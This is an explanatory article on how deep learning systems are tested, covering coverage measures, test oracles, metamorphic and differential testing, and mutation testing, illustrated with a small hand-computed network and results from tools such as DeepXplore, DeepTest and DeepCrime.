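# Testing deep learning systems by input similarity, label changes and internal states

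## What it means to test a trained network

In software engineering, deep learning testing means looking for wrong behaviour in programs that contain deep neural networks. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, and training automatically adjusts those numbers until the formula gives mostly right answers on a collection of examples. Engineers use such networks to transcribe speech, sort images, flag malicious files and steer cars. Research on testing them is young. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) surveyed 144 papers on testing machine learning of all kinds and found that 85% had appeared since 2016.

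Ordinary software testing starts from a specification, which states what each piece of a program should do. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) contrasts a function that computes tax deductions from income and expenses with one that transcribes an audio file. The first function's documentation cites the relevant part of the tax code, so a programmer can write the function from that text and a tester can check any result against it. Nobody knows how to write down the mapping from sound waves to words, which is why developers use machine learning for transcription. Kästner argues that "correct" loses its meaning for the transcriber. Developers can only ask whether it works well enough, on average, on some test recordings, and the rest of the product has to tolerate some wrong answers.

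A network learns its rules from its training data. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out that developers influence those rules only indirectly, by changing the data, the features or the network's layout, and mostly do not know what the rules are. Poor data therefore directly causes poor behaviour, as *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) notes.

### A network small enough to check by hand

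The vocabulary is easier to understand with a small example. The following six lines are a complete neural network that takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and assigns the pair to class A or class B.

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
A  = h1 + h3
B  = h2 + 0.1
label = "A" if A > B else "B"
```

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the sum through a simple function. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, write the sum as u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where the v's are the outputs of the preceding neurons. The most popular function is ReLU, max(0, u), which keeps u if it is positive and otherwise returns zero. In the toy network, h3 has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.

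Neurons are arranged in layers. Here x1 and x2 form the input layer, h1 to h3 form a hidden layer, and A and B form the output layer, which skips the ReLU step. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The two outputs are class scores, and the network labels the input with the higher-scoring class. The weights above are hand-picked, but normally training would find them, and for far more neurons. ResNet50, one of the image classifiers that Pei and colleagues tested, has 94,059 neurons.

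Five inputs are enough to show most of what can go right or wrong.

| Input | (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score A | Score B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | A |
| q | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | A |
| t | (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | B |
| u | (0.40, 0.28) | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.1 | A |
| v | (0.38, 0.30) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.1 | B |

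In the row for q, h1 is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, h2 is zero because the reverse difference is negative, and h3 is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Score A is then 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, which is higher than B's 0.1.

### Why running all the code proves little

Testers of ordinary programs often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests execute, because bugs can go unnoticed in lines that rarely run. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input equals one specific hexadecimal value. Random tests will almost never hit that value, but a coverage report will at least show that some lines have not run.

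The toy network gives no such hint, because any single input, such as p, executes all six lines. Branch coverage, a stricter measure, also requires both outcomes of each if-statement. One input with label A and one with label B, such as p and t, would satisfy it. Changing the 0.1 in the fifth line to 0.5 moves input u from A to B, which may be a serious error, but the coverage report does not change.

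Full-size networks behave the same way. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly picked inputs through each of fifteen networks, which handled handwritten digits, photographs, driving scenes, PDF files and Android apps. Line coverage of the Python code was 100% every time. They also measured the share of neurons the inputs activated, counting a neuron as active if its output, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.75 for at least one of the ten. The share ranged from 0.3% in ResNet50, or roughly 280 neurons, to 33.1%. They also report that for most of the systems, a single random input reached 100% code coverage with under 10% of the neurons active.

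The 100% code coverage should hold well beyond these fifteen networks, because people write networks so that the same multiplications and additions run whatever the input is. The neuron percentages are less solid because they depend on the threshold, and a lower one would have raised them. But the case against code coverage needs only the 100%. Sun and colleagues explain the underlying problem by saying that a network's control flow, the order in which its instructions run, does not capture what the network learned in training.

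### Failures and faults

Without a specification, developers use examples with known answers. They set the network's weights using a training set and hold back the other examples as a test set. To test the network, they compare its label for each test example with the true label, which usually comes from a person. Zhang and colleagues define correctness as the probability Pr[f(x) = c(x)], where f(x) is the network's label, c(x) is the true label, and x comes from the data that the system will receive in future. Since that data isn't available yet, developers estimate the probability from the share of test examples that the network labels correctly.

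Suppose a person would label a point A whenever x1 is larger than x2. The toy network then gets four of the five inputs right (80%). Its answer on v is a failure, which means a wrong output on a particular input. The fault is the underlying cause, here the constant 0.1 in score B, which tips close cases towards B. The network fails on (0.30, 0.25) for the same reason, and deleting the constant corrects both answers. If the person instead wants A only when x1 exceeds x2 by at least 0.09, all five answers are right and the constant is useful. Nothing in the network's arithmetic favours either rule.

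Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) observe in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a network can misbehave even when its code is free of bugs, because someone chose a bad training setting or gathered an unrepresentative training set. They looked for faults in 1,059 items from GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. The online items yielded 149 faults specific to deep learning, and the interviews yielded 226. Without the interviews, the final taxonomy would have lacked 27 of its 92 narrowest categories. As the researchers had expected, online discussions lean towards problems in code, so a study that relies on public repositories alone probably understates faults in data and training.

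A wrong prediction does not necessarily mean that the training program has a bug, because every model leaves some residual error, as *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) argues. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls misclassifications "failure cases" for much the same reason. Good performance on held-out data does not show that the program is free of bugs either, since according to the 2022 paper it cannot reliably separate networks trained by clean programs from those trained by buggy ones.

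There is no settled view on whether a misbehaving network contains a fault. *Arachne* (2019), which presents a method for repairing networks, treats this as a philosophical question and leaves it open, but suggests that people commit faults when they write code poorly, whereas faults emerge when training goes poorly. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) takes the narrower view that a fault exists when a network's behaviour is inadequate for its task and the root cause is human error during development or training. On that definition, the toy network's 0.1 is a fault only if someone's mistake caused it. A tester usually sees the failure long before knowing who made a mistake, if anyone did, so it seems more practical to use "fault" for any underlying cause, whether it lies in the data, the training code, the settings or what the network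 learned.

To show that a testing method finds faults, researchers need networks with known faults, and few good examples exist. Jahangirova and colleagues reviewed 490 faults in five public collections and judged 305 suitable for study. They then checked four conditions: the faulty code had to match the original bug report, the fix had to match the original fix, the training data had to match what the report described, and the data had to be realistic. Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all four. After relaxing the data conditions for one type of fault, where the data hardly matters, the team tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49. When a paper claims that a method "detects real faults", it is therefore worth checking which faults the researchers used.

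### Judging a run, and judging a set of tests

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare every practical oracle with an imaginary one, the ground truth, which always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if it never accepts behaviour that the ground truth rejects, and complete if it accepts everything that the ground truth accepts. In general, no practical oracle is both sound and complete.

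The tax code serves as the oracle for the tax function, but the transcriber needs a person to listen to the audio, which is slow and costs money. Zhang and colleagues report that companies usually buy labels from specialist firms, and that the lack of reliable oracles makes false alarms common in machine learning testing. Cheaper substitutes are therefore appealing, such as the expectation that two nearly identical inputs should get the same label.

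Adequacy is how thoroughly the test set as a whole exercises the system, by some stated measure. A test set can be inadequate even if the system passes every test according to the oracle. For example, if p and u are the only tests of the toy network, the score is 100%, because both inputs get the right label under either of the rules above. But neither input activates h2 or h3, so the tests would miss an error in those two neurons.

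In 2019, Zhang and colleagues compared traditional and machine learning testing in a table and listed the adequacy criteria for machine learning as "unknown". Many candidates now exist. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers that use such measures, but still lists the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

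### Three places to look

A tester can examine a network's inputs, its outputs or the activations in between. Testing theory allows activations to count as behaviour even though users never see them. Barr and colleagues define an observation as anything about a run that a tester can discern and give a meaning to, including its execution time, the power it consumes and the heat it gives off.

Inputs p and q both score 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, so a tester cannot tell the two runs apart even from the full scores. But p gets its whole A score through h1, while q gets 0.7 of its 0.8 through h3. If h3 had learned an irrelevant pattern, the network would be classifying q correctly only by luck, and p would be unaffected.

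*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) reports a similar result for a real speech network whose neurons communicate in pulses. Of 699,250 altered inputs that kept their class, 617,941 (88.4%) changed the activations at the output of the network's second block. The median relative change was about 0.65, including the inputs that caused no change. Keeping the same class is a looser condition than keeping identical scores, and the result comes from a single network of an unusual kind. The measurements also don't show whether any of the internal changes did harm.

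Inputs u and v, by contrast, differ by only 0.02 in each coordinate, and both activate only h1, at 0.12 and 0.08. B's score of 0.1 falls between those two values, so u gets A and v gets B. Grouping the four inputs by distance would therefore pair u with v and separate p from q, the opposite of grouping them by label. This is true whether the tester measures distance between inputs (0.70 for p and q, 0.03 for u and v) or between hidden activations (0.99 and 0.04).

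## Judging a network by similar inputs and changed labels

Many testing methods search for pairs of nearly identical inputs that the network labels differently. If the network labels input u as A and a similar input v as B, a tester who knows that u belongs in class A can report a failure on v without paying anyone to label it. The tester does this by assuming that two inputs this similar must belong to the same class. The methods differ mainly in what they treat as similar.

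### Distance as a measure of similarity

Sun and colleagues give the rule a formal definition. Ideally, a tester would check that F̂(x) = F(x) for every possible input x, where F̂(x) is the network's label and F(x) is the label that a person with perfect perception would give. There are far too many inputs for that, so the tester starts from a finite set X of correctly labelled inputs. A new input x′ passes if X contains some x that is close to x′ and F̂(x′) = F̂(x). Two inputs are close if

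```
‖x − x′‖p ≤ b
```

The left-hand side is a norm, which reduces the differences between two inputs to a single distance, and b is the largest distance that still counts as close. The value of p determines the formula. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes in every coordinate, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change in any one coordinate. From u to v each coordinate changes by 0.02, so the distance is 0.04 under L1, 0.028 under L2 and 0.02 under L∞. If b is 0.03, the label change on v is a failure under L2 and L∞, but under L1 the inputs are too far apart to compare.

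The choice of norm matters for photographs too. Sun and colleagues tested VGG16, a large image classifier, and found an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the network gets it wrong. It was a picture of a traffic light that the network labelled "lipstick". The changes were very small under L∞, the norm the team used, but they affected around half of the pixels, and L1 would have added them up. The team notes that nobody agrees on the best norm and that both the norm and b probably depend on the problem.

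A tester who chooses b assumes that the true label stays the same within b of each labelled input. Suppose a person wants A only when x1 exceeds x2 by at least 0.09. Under L∞, p can then move by 0.355 in any direction before its true label changes, but u can move by only 0.015 and q by only 0.005. A single b that is safe for q would barely test the area around p, while one that suits p would be wrong for u and q. To set b properly, the tester would need to know how far each input is from the true boundary between classes, and a tester who knew that would have little need for the oracle.

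Sun and colleagues partly avoid the problem by plotting how many adversarial examples lie within each distance, so readers can apply their own limit. On ten networks for handwritten digits, all at least 97% accurate, between 2.4% and 21.1% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, depending on the network and which internal changes the search targeted. These percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the search deliberately looked for problems.

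### Changes that should not alter the answer

A norm measures only the size of a change, but some large changes don't matter. Brightening a photograph of a road can change every pixel, but the photograph still shows the same road. Metamorphic testing makes use of this. The tester writes a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the outputs of different runs should relate when their inputs relate in a known way. For example, a program p that adds two numbers should satisfy p(a, b) = p(a, 0) + p(b, 0), and a tester can check this without knowing any of the sums.

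In the toy network, adding the same amount to both coordinates is roughly equivalent to brightening. It leaves x1 − x2 unchanged, so it should not change the label under either rule the person might have in mind. The network correctly labels (0.1, 0.4) as B. Adding 0.5 to both coordinates gives (0.6, 0.9), where h2 is 0.3 and h3 is 0.5. Score A is now 0.5 and score B is 0.4, so the network wrongly answers A. The brightness relation catches this failure even though the two inputs are 0.5 apart, which is too far for any sensible b to link them.

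Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, a tool that applies such relations to self-driving cars. They tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network takes camera images and outputs a steering angle. DeepTest changes the brightness or contrast of the images, shifts, scales, shears, rotates or blurs them, or adds artificial fog or rain. It can also combine these changes, favouring combinations that activate more neurons.

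A steering angle has no class label that could flip, and a car can safely steer slightly differently in rain. Requiring identical angles would produce many false alarms, so Tian and colleagues allow some error:

```
(human angle − network's angle on altered image)² ≤ λ · MSE
```

The human angle is the driver's steering angle when the camera took the original image. MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, so a less accurate network is allowed larger differences from the human angle. The tester chooses λ. Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06, with angles scaled so that 1 means 25 degrees. If the error uses the same scale, a λ of 5 lets the network's angle differ from the driver's by √0.30, or about 0.55, which is nearly 14 degrees and more than half of the car's maximum.

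The number of reported failures depends heavily on this setting. The counts below cover all three networks, and "simple changes" means all changes except fog, rain and the guided combinations.

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

For the simple changes, the team also dropped any setting, such as a particular angle of rotation, where the network's average error differed from its error on the originals by more than a chosen amount (0.03 in the table). They did this because a large rise in error suggests that the right answer itself has changed. But the error would also rise if a network failed on nearly every brightened image, so this filter may discard some of the worst failures along with the false alarms.

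At a λ of 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures, including 820 from the guided combinations. Rambo had 4,112 of them, or 65%, in fog, but only 27 in rain, where Chauffeur had 650. Thousands of these failures could easily come from one fault, such as a training set with no foggy roads.

### Running several networks on one input

In differential testing, the tester runs two or more networks built for the same task on the same input and looks for disagreement. This requires neither a distance nor a relation. Suppose someone has a copy of the toy network without the constant 0.1 in score B. The two networks agree on p, q, t and u, but on v the original outputs B and the copy outputs A. At least one must be wrong, and which one depends on the rule the person has in mind.

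DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues presented in 2017, searches for such inputs automatically. It starts from an unlabelled input, the seed, which all the networks put in the same class c. It then picks one network j at random and changes the input x so as to increase this quantity:

```
(sum of F_k(x)[c] over the other networks k) − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)
```

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. Increasing the first part keeps the other networks predicting class c, while the second part pushes network j towards a different prediction. The last part, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet, which steers the search towards unused parts of the network. The settings λ1 and λ2 balance the three parts.

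DeepXplore increases the total by gradient ascent. The gradient lists how fast the total rises as each coordinate of the input increases. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and changes the input in small steps until the networks disagree.

A single step is enough to find an input on which the toy network and its copy disagree. Here u is the seed, the original is network j, λ1 is 2, and the neuron term is left out. Applying softmax to the scores at u gives A a probability of 0.505 in the original and 0.530 in the copy. The slope of the total is about −0.25 for x1 and +0.25 for x2. With a step size of 0.08, x1 falls by 0.02 and x2 rises by 0.02, which takes u almost exactly to v, where the two networks disagree.

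This procedure could produce inputs that would never occur, so DeepXplore restricts each step. For lighting changes, it adds the same amount to every pixel. To keep Android apps working, it may only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions.

Pei and colleagues ran the search from 2,000 seeds for each of their fifteen networks and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. With good settings, finding the first disagreement took about a second or less on a laptop for four of the five kinds of data, and roughly six to eight seconds for Android apps. One driving network correctly turned left for a road image but turned right into the guardrail for a slightly darker version. The search works less well on nearly identical networks. When the training sets of two small digit-recognition networks differed by one example, it found no disagreement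 within 1,000 steps. When they differed by 10,000 examples, it took 257 steps on average.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, and DeepXplore requires access to the networks' weights. In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) describe a search that needs only the networks' outputs. They first train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into an image and a discriminator learns to separate generated images from real ones. The search then works on the lists of numbers instead of the pixels. It keeps 100 lists of 100 numbers each, repeatedly combines and alters them, and retains those whose images score well on divergence and diversity.

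Divergence is the straight-line distance between the two networks' lists of class probabilities, plus 1 if their labels differ. Two lists with the same top class are always less than 1 apart, so adding 1 ensures that every disagreement scores higher than every agreement. Diversity measures how much an image differs from those already found. On one pair of networks, searching for divergence alone produced 109,146 disagreements, many of them redundant, and adding the diversity score reduced the total to 80,700. Pei and colleagues had already warned that raw counts mean little for images, because tiny changes to an image that causes one disagreement produce many more with the same cause.

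Given the same time on eight pairs of image classifiers, DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz, an earlier tool that alters existing images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues mainly have in mind a company choosing between two models of similar accuracy. A disagreement helps the company even before anyone knows which model is wrong, because it shows an input on which the choice matters.

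### Where the rule breaks down

The most obvious problem is that two inputs can be close enough for the rule to apply and still have different true labels. If the person wants a margin of 0.09, the toy network labels both u and v correctly, and the reported failure on v is a false alarm. A missed failure is worse because nobody notices it. Input (0.8, 0.9) is within 0.1 of q under L∞, and the network labels both A. With b at 0.1 the new input passes, although its true label is B because x2 is now the larger coordinate.

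Driving images have the same problem. Tian and colleagues note that after a rotation of 30 degrees, nobody can state the correct steering angle without looking at what the image now contains. They checked DeepTest's 6,339 reports by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. The rate was 8% for simple changes and under 1% for fog. These results are encouraging, but the team was checking its own tool and calls the check subjective. The generous tolerance also keeps borderline cases out of the reports, so a stricter λ would probably raise the rate. And because the team checked only the reports, we can't tell from this how many failures the oracle missed.

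Differential testing produces its own kind of false alarm when a generated image has no right answer, as with a blend of two digits. Three people judged samples of DiffGAN's images, and a majority accepted 80% to 91% of the digits, depending on the pair of networks. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of objects and animals, they accepted 71% to 78%. The ranges for DRfuzz were 75% to 82% for digits and 58% to 67% for CIFAR-10. When two networks disagree about a rejected image, neither has made a mistake that matters, so more than a fifth of DiffGAN's disagreements on CIFAR-10 were of no use as failures, even after two automatic filters for bad images.

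Comparing networks also fails to reveal a mistake they all make. The toy network and its copy, for example, both wrongly label (0.6, 0.9) as A because they share h3. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider it minor, since developers mostly build and train their networks independently and the networks are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

The figures that Aghababaeyan and colleagues give for their networks suggest otherwise. Two of the networks had the same design and the same CIFAR-10 training data but were trained with different optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights). On the 10,000 ordinary test images, the weaker network made 1,090 errors and the stronger one 722, but they disagreed on only 959 images. So the two must have given the same wrong label on at least 131 images, and by similar arithmetic on at most 426. A comparison of the two would therefore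 miss between 18% and 59% of the stronger network's errors. Another pair had the same design but partly different training images, and the same calculation gives at least 80 shared errors. Separate training runs clearly don't make errors independent, though networks with less in common might share fewer.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the compared networks disagreed on only 18 of 10,000 adversarial digit images. The other 9,982 must have fooled either all the networks in the same way or none of them, but the count does not distinguish between these cases.

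A network can give the right label for the wrong reason. Input q passes every test described so far. All inputs within 0.04 of it under L∞ get label A, which is correct for all of them if A means that x1 is the larger coordinate. Darkening q by up to 0.3 in both coordinates leaves the label at A, and the copy of the network also gives A. But most of q's score for A comes from h3, which responds to the sum of the coordinates, while the person's rule depends only on their difference. Setting h3 to zero lowers q's score for A to 0.1, the same as its score for B, and the label changes to B because the toy code resolves ties that way. Input p has the same scores as q, but its score for A does not fall when h3 is set to zero.

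The faulty reason matters because it causes failures elsewhere. The same h3 produces the wrong answer on (0.6, 0.9). The brightness relation did catch that failure, but only from a different starting point and only because the tester thought of brightness. A tester can also easily call h3 irrelevant when the person's rule fits in one line. A network that recognises faces or speech has no such rule to compare the neurons with, so a tester who looks inside still has to work out which activations are wrong.

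### Why testers use it anyway

The main argument for the rule is that it reduces labelling. A tester can turn one labelled image into many tests by varying its brightness or adding different amounts of fog, without labelling each new image. Differential testing can start from unlabelled images. With three or more networks, a majority vote can also provide provisional labels for the new inputs. Pei and colleagues retrained their digit networks on inputs labelled this way, and accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than when they retrained with the same number of random or adversarial images. The majority can be wrong, however, and retraining on its labels would then reinforce the error.

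The failures can also help repair a network. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with two-thirds of their foggy and rainy images and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and it did slightly better on the original images. The fog in the training and test images came from the same image-editing effects, so the improvement may not carry over fully to real fog.

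Pei and colleagues used disagreements between two digit-recognition networks to find mislabelled training data. They trained one network on clean data and the other on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". They then used DeepXplore to generate images that the clean network classified as 9 and the other as 1, and searched for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. The method required a network trained on clean data, which a developer whose only dataset is corrupted would not have.

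## Altering the network to see whether the tests notice

Setting h3 to zero changed the toy network's label for q, so a tester can learn something by altering the network instead of the input. Mutation testing does this systematically to judge the tests. The tester makes many copies of a program, each with a small error added, and runs the test set on all of these copies, which are called mutants. A test set kills a mutant if the mutant's results differ from the original program's, and otherwise the mutant survives. A test set that misses many deliberate errors will probably miss accidental ones too.

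In ordinary software, a typical mutant has a minus sign where the original program has a plus. Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, an assumption from 1978 that tests that catch all the simple errors in a program will also catch more complex ones. Studies of ordinary software strongly support it, as Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. But according to *TensorMutation* (2026), a later paper from the same group, researchers applied the assumption to neural networks without checking it.

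### Scoring a test set

If A is the right label whenever x1 is larger than x2, the unaltered toy network already fails on v. The tester removes v because a failure on it would give no information about the alteration, which leaves p, q, t and u as the tests.

One possible mutant changes the weight of h3 from 1 to −1, so that the fourth line of the code reads A = h1 − h3. Inputs p, t and u don't activate h3, so their scores stay the same. If they were the only tests, the mutant would survive, and adding more inputs with x1 + x2 below 1 wouldn't change that. Input q activates h3, so its score for A falls from 0.8 to −0.6. Its label changes to B, which kills the mutant.

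The simplest mutation score is a fraction:

```
mutation score = mutants killed / all mutants
```

Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) use this version in *ADEPT*, a tool that runs many adequacy measures through one interface. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had rejected it in *DeepMutation*, one of the first two papers to apply the method to neural networks. They count a mutant as killed if it mislabels even one input that the original labels correctly, and a large test set does that to nearly every mutant. They therefore count classes as well:

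```
mutation score = (classes killed, summed over all mutants)
                 / (number of mutants × number of classes)
```

A test set kills class c in a mutant if the set contains an input that the original network correctly labels c but the mutant labels as something else. In the example above, q kills class A, but t keeps its label, so class B survives. The simple score for this one mutant is 100%, and the class-based score is 50%.

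When Ma and colleagues tried the class-based score on three image classifiers, test sets drawn evenly from all ten classes always scored higher than sets drawn mostly from one. The formula makes this result likely, because a test set with few examples of a class has little chance of killing that class. Their results on test set size are more informative. Mutants of one classifier mislabelled an average of 17.2% of 1,000 test images but only 3.8% of 5,000 training images, although the original classifier had labelled every image in both sets correctly. The team argues that inputs near the decision boundary, where the label switches, kill more mutants.

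### Altering before or after training

Changing the weight of h3 alters a trained network. DeepMutation defines eight such alterations, including adding random noise to weights, swapping two neurons and disabling a layer. DeepMutation++, its 2019 successor, adds nine for recurrent networks, which process sequences. A tester can make these mutants quickly because they need no further training.

DeepMutation also has eight alterations to the training data or code, after which the tester retrains the network. They include duplicating examples, changing labels and deleting a layer. Ma and colleagues say they did not intend any of their alterations to simulate human mistakes.

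DeepCrime, which Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella presented in 2021, is designed to simulate real faults. Its 24 alterations are drawn from 793 such faults, including those in the taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues. DeepCrime can mislabel or delete training data, lower the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights), or replace the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). It then retrains the network, so one mistake can affect every weight.

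Retraining is slow. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which DeepCrime took roughly 60 to 150 times as long as tools that alter finished networks. The lower figure comes from *MuFF* (2025), which adds two new ways of altering a finished network and checks that the mutants are stable. MuFF's mutants were slightly less sensitive to test set quality than DeepCrime's.

### When a mutant counts as killed

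Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so the same code and data produce a slightly different network each time. If a tester retrained the original network without altering anything, the new copy would almost certainly get some input wrong that the old one got right, which would count as a kill under Ma and colleagues' rule.

DeepCrime decides whether a mutant is killed using a statistical rule that Jahangirova and Tonella proposed in 2020. As Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021) explain in *DeepMetis*, the tester trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares the two sets of accuracies. The mutant counts as killed if the difference has a p-value below 0.05 and a non-negligible effect size. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alteration had no effect. The effect size measures how large the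 difference is, which matters because with enough runs even a trivial difference will have a p-value below 0.05.

The made-up accuracies below, in per cent, show why one run of each network is not enough. The table has five runs per network instead of 20 to keep it short.

| Network | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
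| Mutant with some data deleted | 96.9 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Mutant with some labels changed | 96.5 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.6 |

The data-deletion mutant survives because its mean differs from the original's by only 0.1 points, and a t-test, a standard test for comparing two means, gives a p-value of about 0.52. A tester who compared only the original's second run with the mutant's third would see a drop of 0.7 points and might report a kill.

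The rule counts the label-change mutant as killed. Its mean is 0.5 points below the original's, with a p-value of about 0.008, and the difference is 2.2 times the standard deviation within each set of runs, which is a large effect. Comparing only the mutant's best run, at 96.9%, with the original's worst, at 96.8%, would suggest that the wrong labels had helped.

The result also depends on how much data the tester deletes or mislabels. DeepCrime searches for the weakest alteration that the tests kill. For deleted data, it first removes 99%. If the tests kill that mutant, it tries 49.5%, and it keeps halving the remaining range until it finds the limit. It then repeats the search using the training data as the tests, assuming that a network is most sensitive to the data it was trained on. In an example from Riccio and colleagues, the training data kills every mutant missing at least 10% of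 its data, while the test set kills only those missing at least 25%. The score for this type of alteration is (99 − 25) / (99 − 10), or 0.83. The overall score is the average over all types.

Testers can also use surviving mutants as targets when generating new inputs. DeepMetis, a tool built by Riccio and colleagues, evolves inputs that several trained copies of the original network get right and copies of the mutant get wrong. It represents handwritten digits as curves and bends the curves instead of changing pixels, which helps keep the digits readable. The new inputs increased the test sets' ability to detect mutants by 63% on average. When the team hid one mutant from the search, the enlarged test set killed it 82% of the time. The hidden mutants also came from DeepCrime, so this result doesn't show how well the new inputs would catch other kinds of fault.

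### Mutants with the same labels and different activations

Mutation testing changes the inside of a network and then checks whether the network's outputs on the tests change. Suppose a mutant of the toy network computes h3 as max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5) instead of subtracting 1. Only q activated h3 in the original, but all four tests activate it in the mutant, with values of 0.5 for p, 1.2 for q, 0.5 for t and 0.18 for u. All four labels stay the same, so the mutant survives. It is still a worse network, because the original correctly labels (0.4, 0.6) as B, while the mutant labels it A, with scores of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

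Comparing activations would have exposed this mutant on every test. It would also have flagged a mutant that doubles h3 and then halves its weight in score A. That mutant's activations differ from the original's whenever h3 is on, but its outputs are the same for every input, so no test that checks only outputs can kill it. A difference in activations therefore isn't enough to show that an alteration matters.

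The statistical rule also misses some changes in the labels, because it compares only total accuracy. A mutant that corrects 50 of the original's errors and makes 50 new ones has the same accuracy and survives. The rule also fails when the task is too easy. In one case Ahmed and colleagues examined, with only 20 training examples, every DeepCrime mutant reached 100% accuracy, while the version with the real fault stayed at about 60%. In several other cases where accuracy had stopped varying, the team could still detect differences by comparing the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its labels. In some cases, even the loss did not change.

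### How closely mutants resemble real faults

Researchers often use mutants in place of real faults. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), for example, takes its artificial faults from a DeepCrime collection of 850 mutants. It excludes mutants made by altering trained networks, because the designers of those alterations did not base them on real faults. If the mutants are unrealistic, the conclusions of such studies may not hold for the mistakes developers make.

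Ahmed and colleagues tested this directly with 86 faults from four public collections. For each fault they trained the faulty version and the corrected version five times, and made mutants of the corrected version with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++. They then worked out a kill probability for every test input, which is the share of runs in which the corrected network got the input right and the faulty or mutated network got it wrong. Writing m for the mutant's kill probability on an input and f for the fault's, they calculated two measures:

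```
coupling = sum of min(m, f) / sum of m
overlap  = sum of min(m, f) / sum of max(m, f)
```

Suppose three inputs have kill probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for a mutant and 0.6, 0.4 and 1 for a real fault. The smaller values for each input add up to 1.0. Dividing that by the mutant's total of 1.2 gives a coupling of 0.83, and dividing it by the sum of the larger values, 2.2, gives an overlap of 0.45. Coupling is high because the inputs that kill the mutant usually reveal the fault too. Overlap is lower mainly because the third input always reveals the fault but never kills the mutant.

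DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64. The team awarded ties to DeepCrime, which inflates these counts, but DeepCrime also did better in a statistical comparison of the medians. Overlap was low for both tools, with typical values of about 0.15 to 0.25 across DeepCrime's alterations and below 0.20 for DeepMutation++'s. Both tools did worse on faults in the training data than on faults in the code. DeepCrime is therefore the better choice for a tester who has the resources to run it, but even its mutants usually fail on quite different inputs from the real fault.

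The "real" faults in this comparison also have problems. Sixty-seven of the 86 come from three collections that Jahangirova and colleagues also reviewed. Of the 142 faults they reviewed from those collections, only 42 (30%) met all four of their conditions for realism. In one of the worst cases, a Stack Overflow user asked why a network never predicted negative values. The collection's compilers did not have the user's data, so they split the list of correct answers from the post into eight columns and trained the network on that. The other 19 faults in Ahmed and colleagues' study come from a collection of flawed datasets with no definitive corrected versions. The team tried several cleaning methods on each dataset and treated the best result as the correction.

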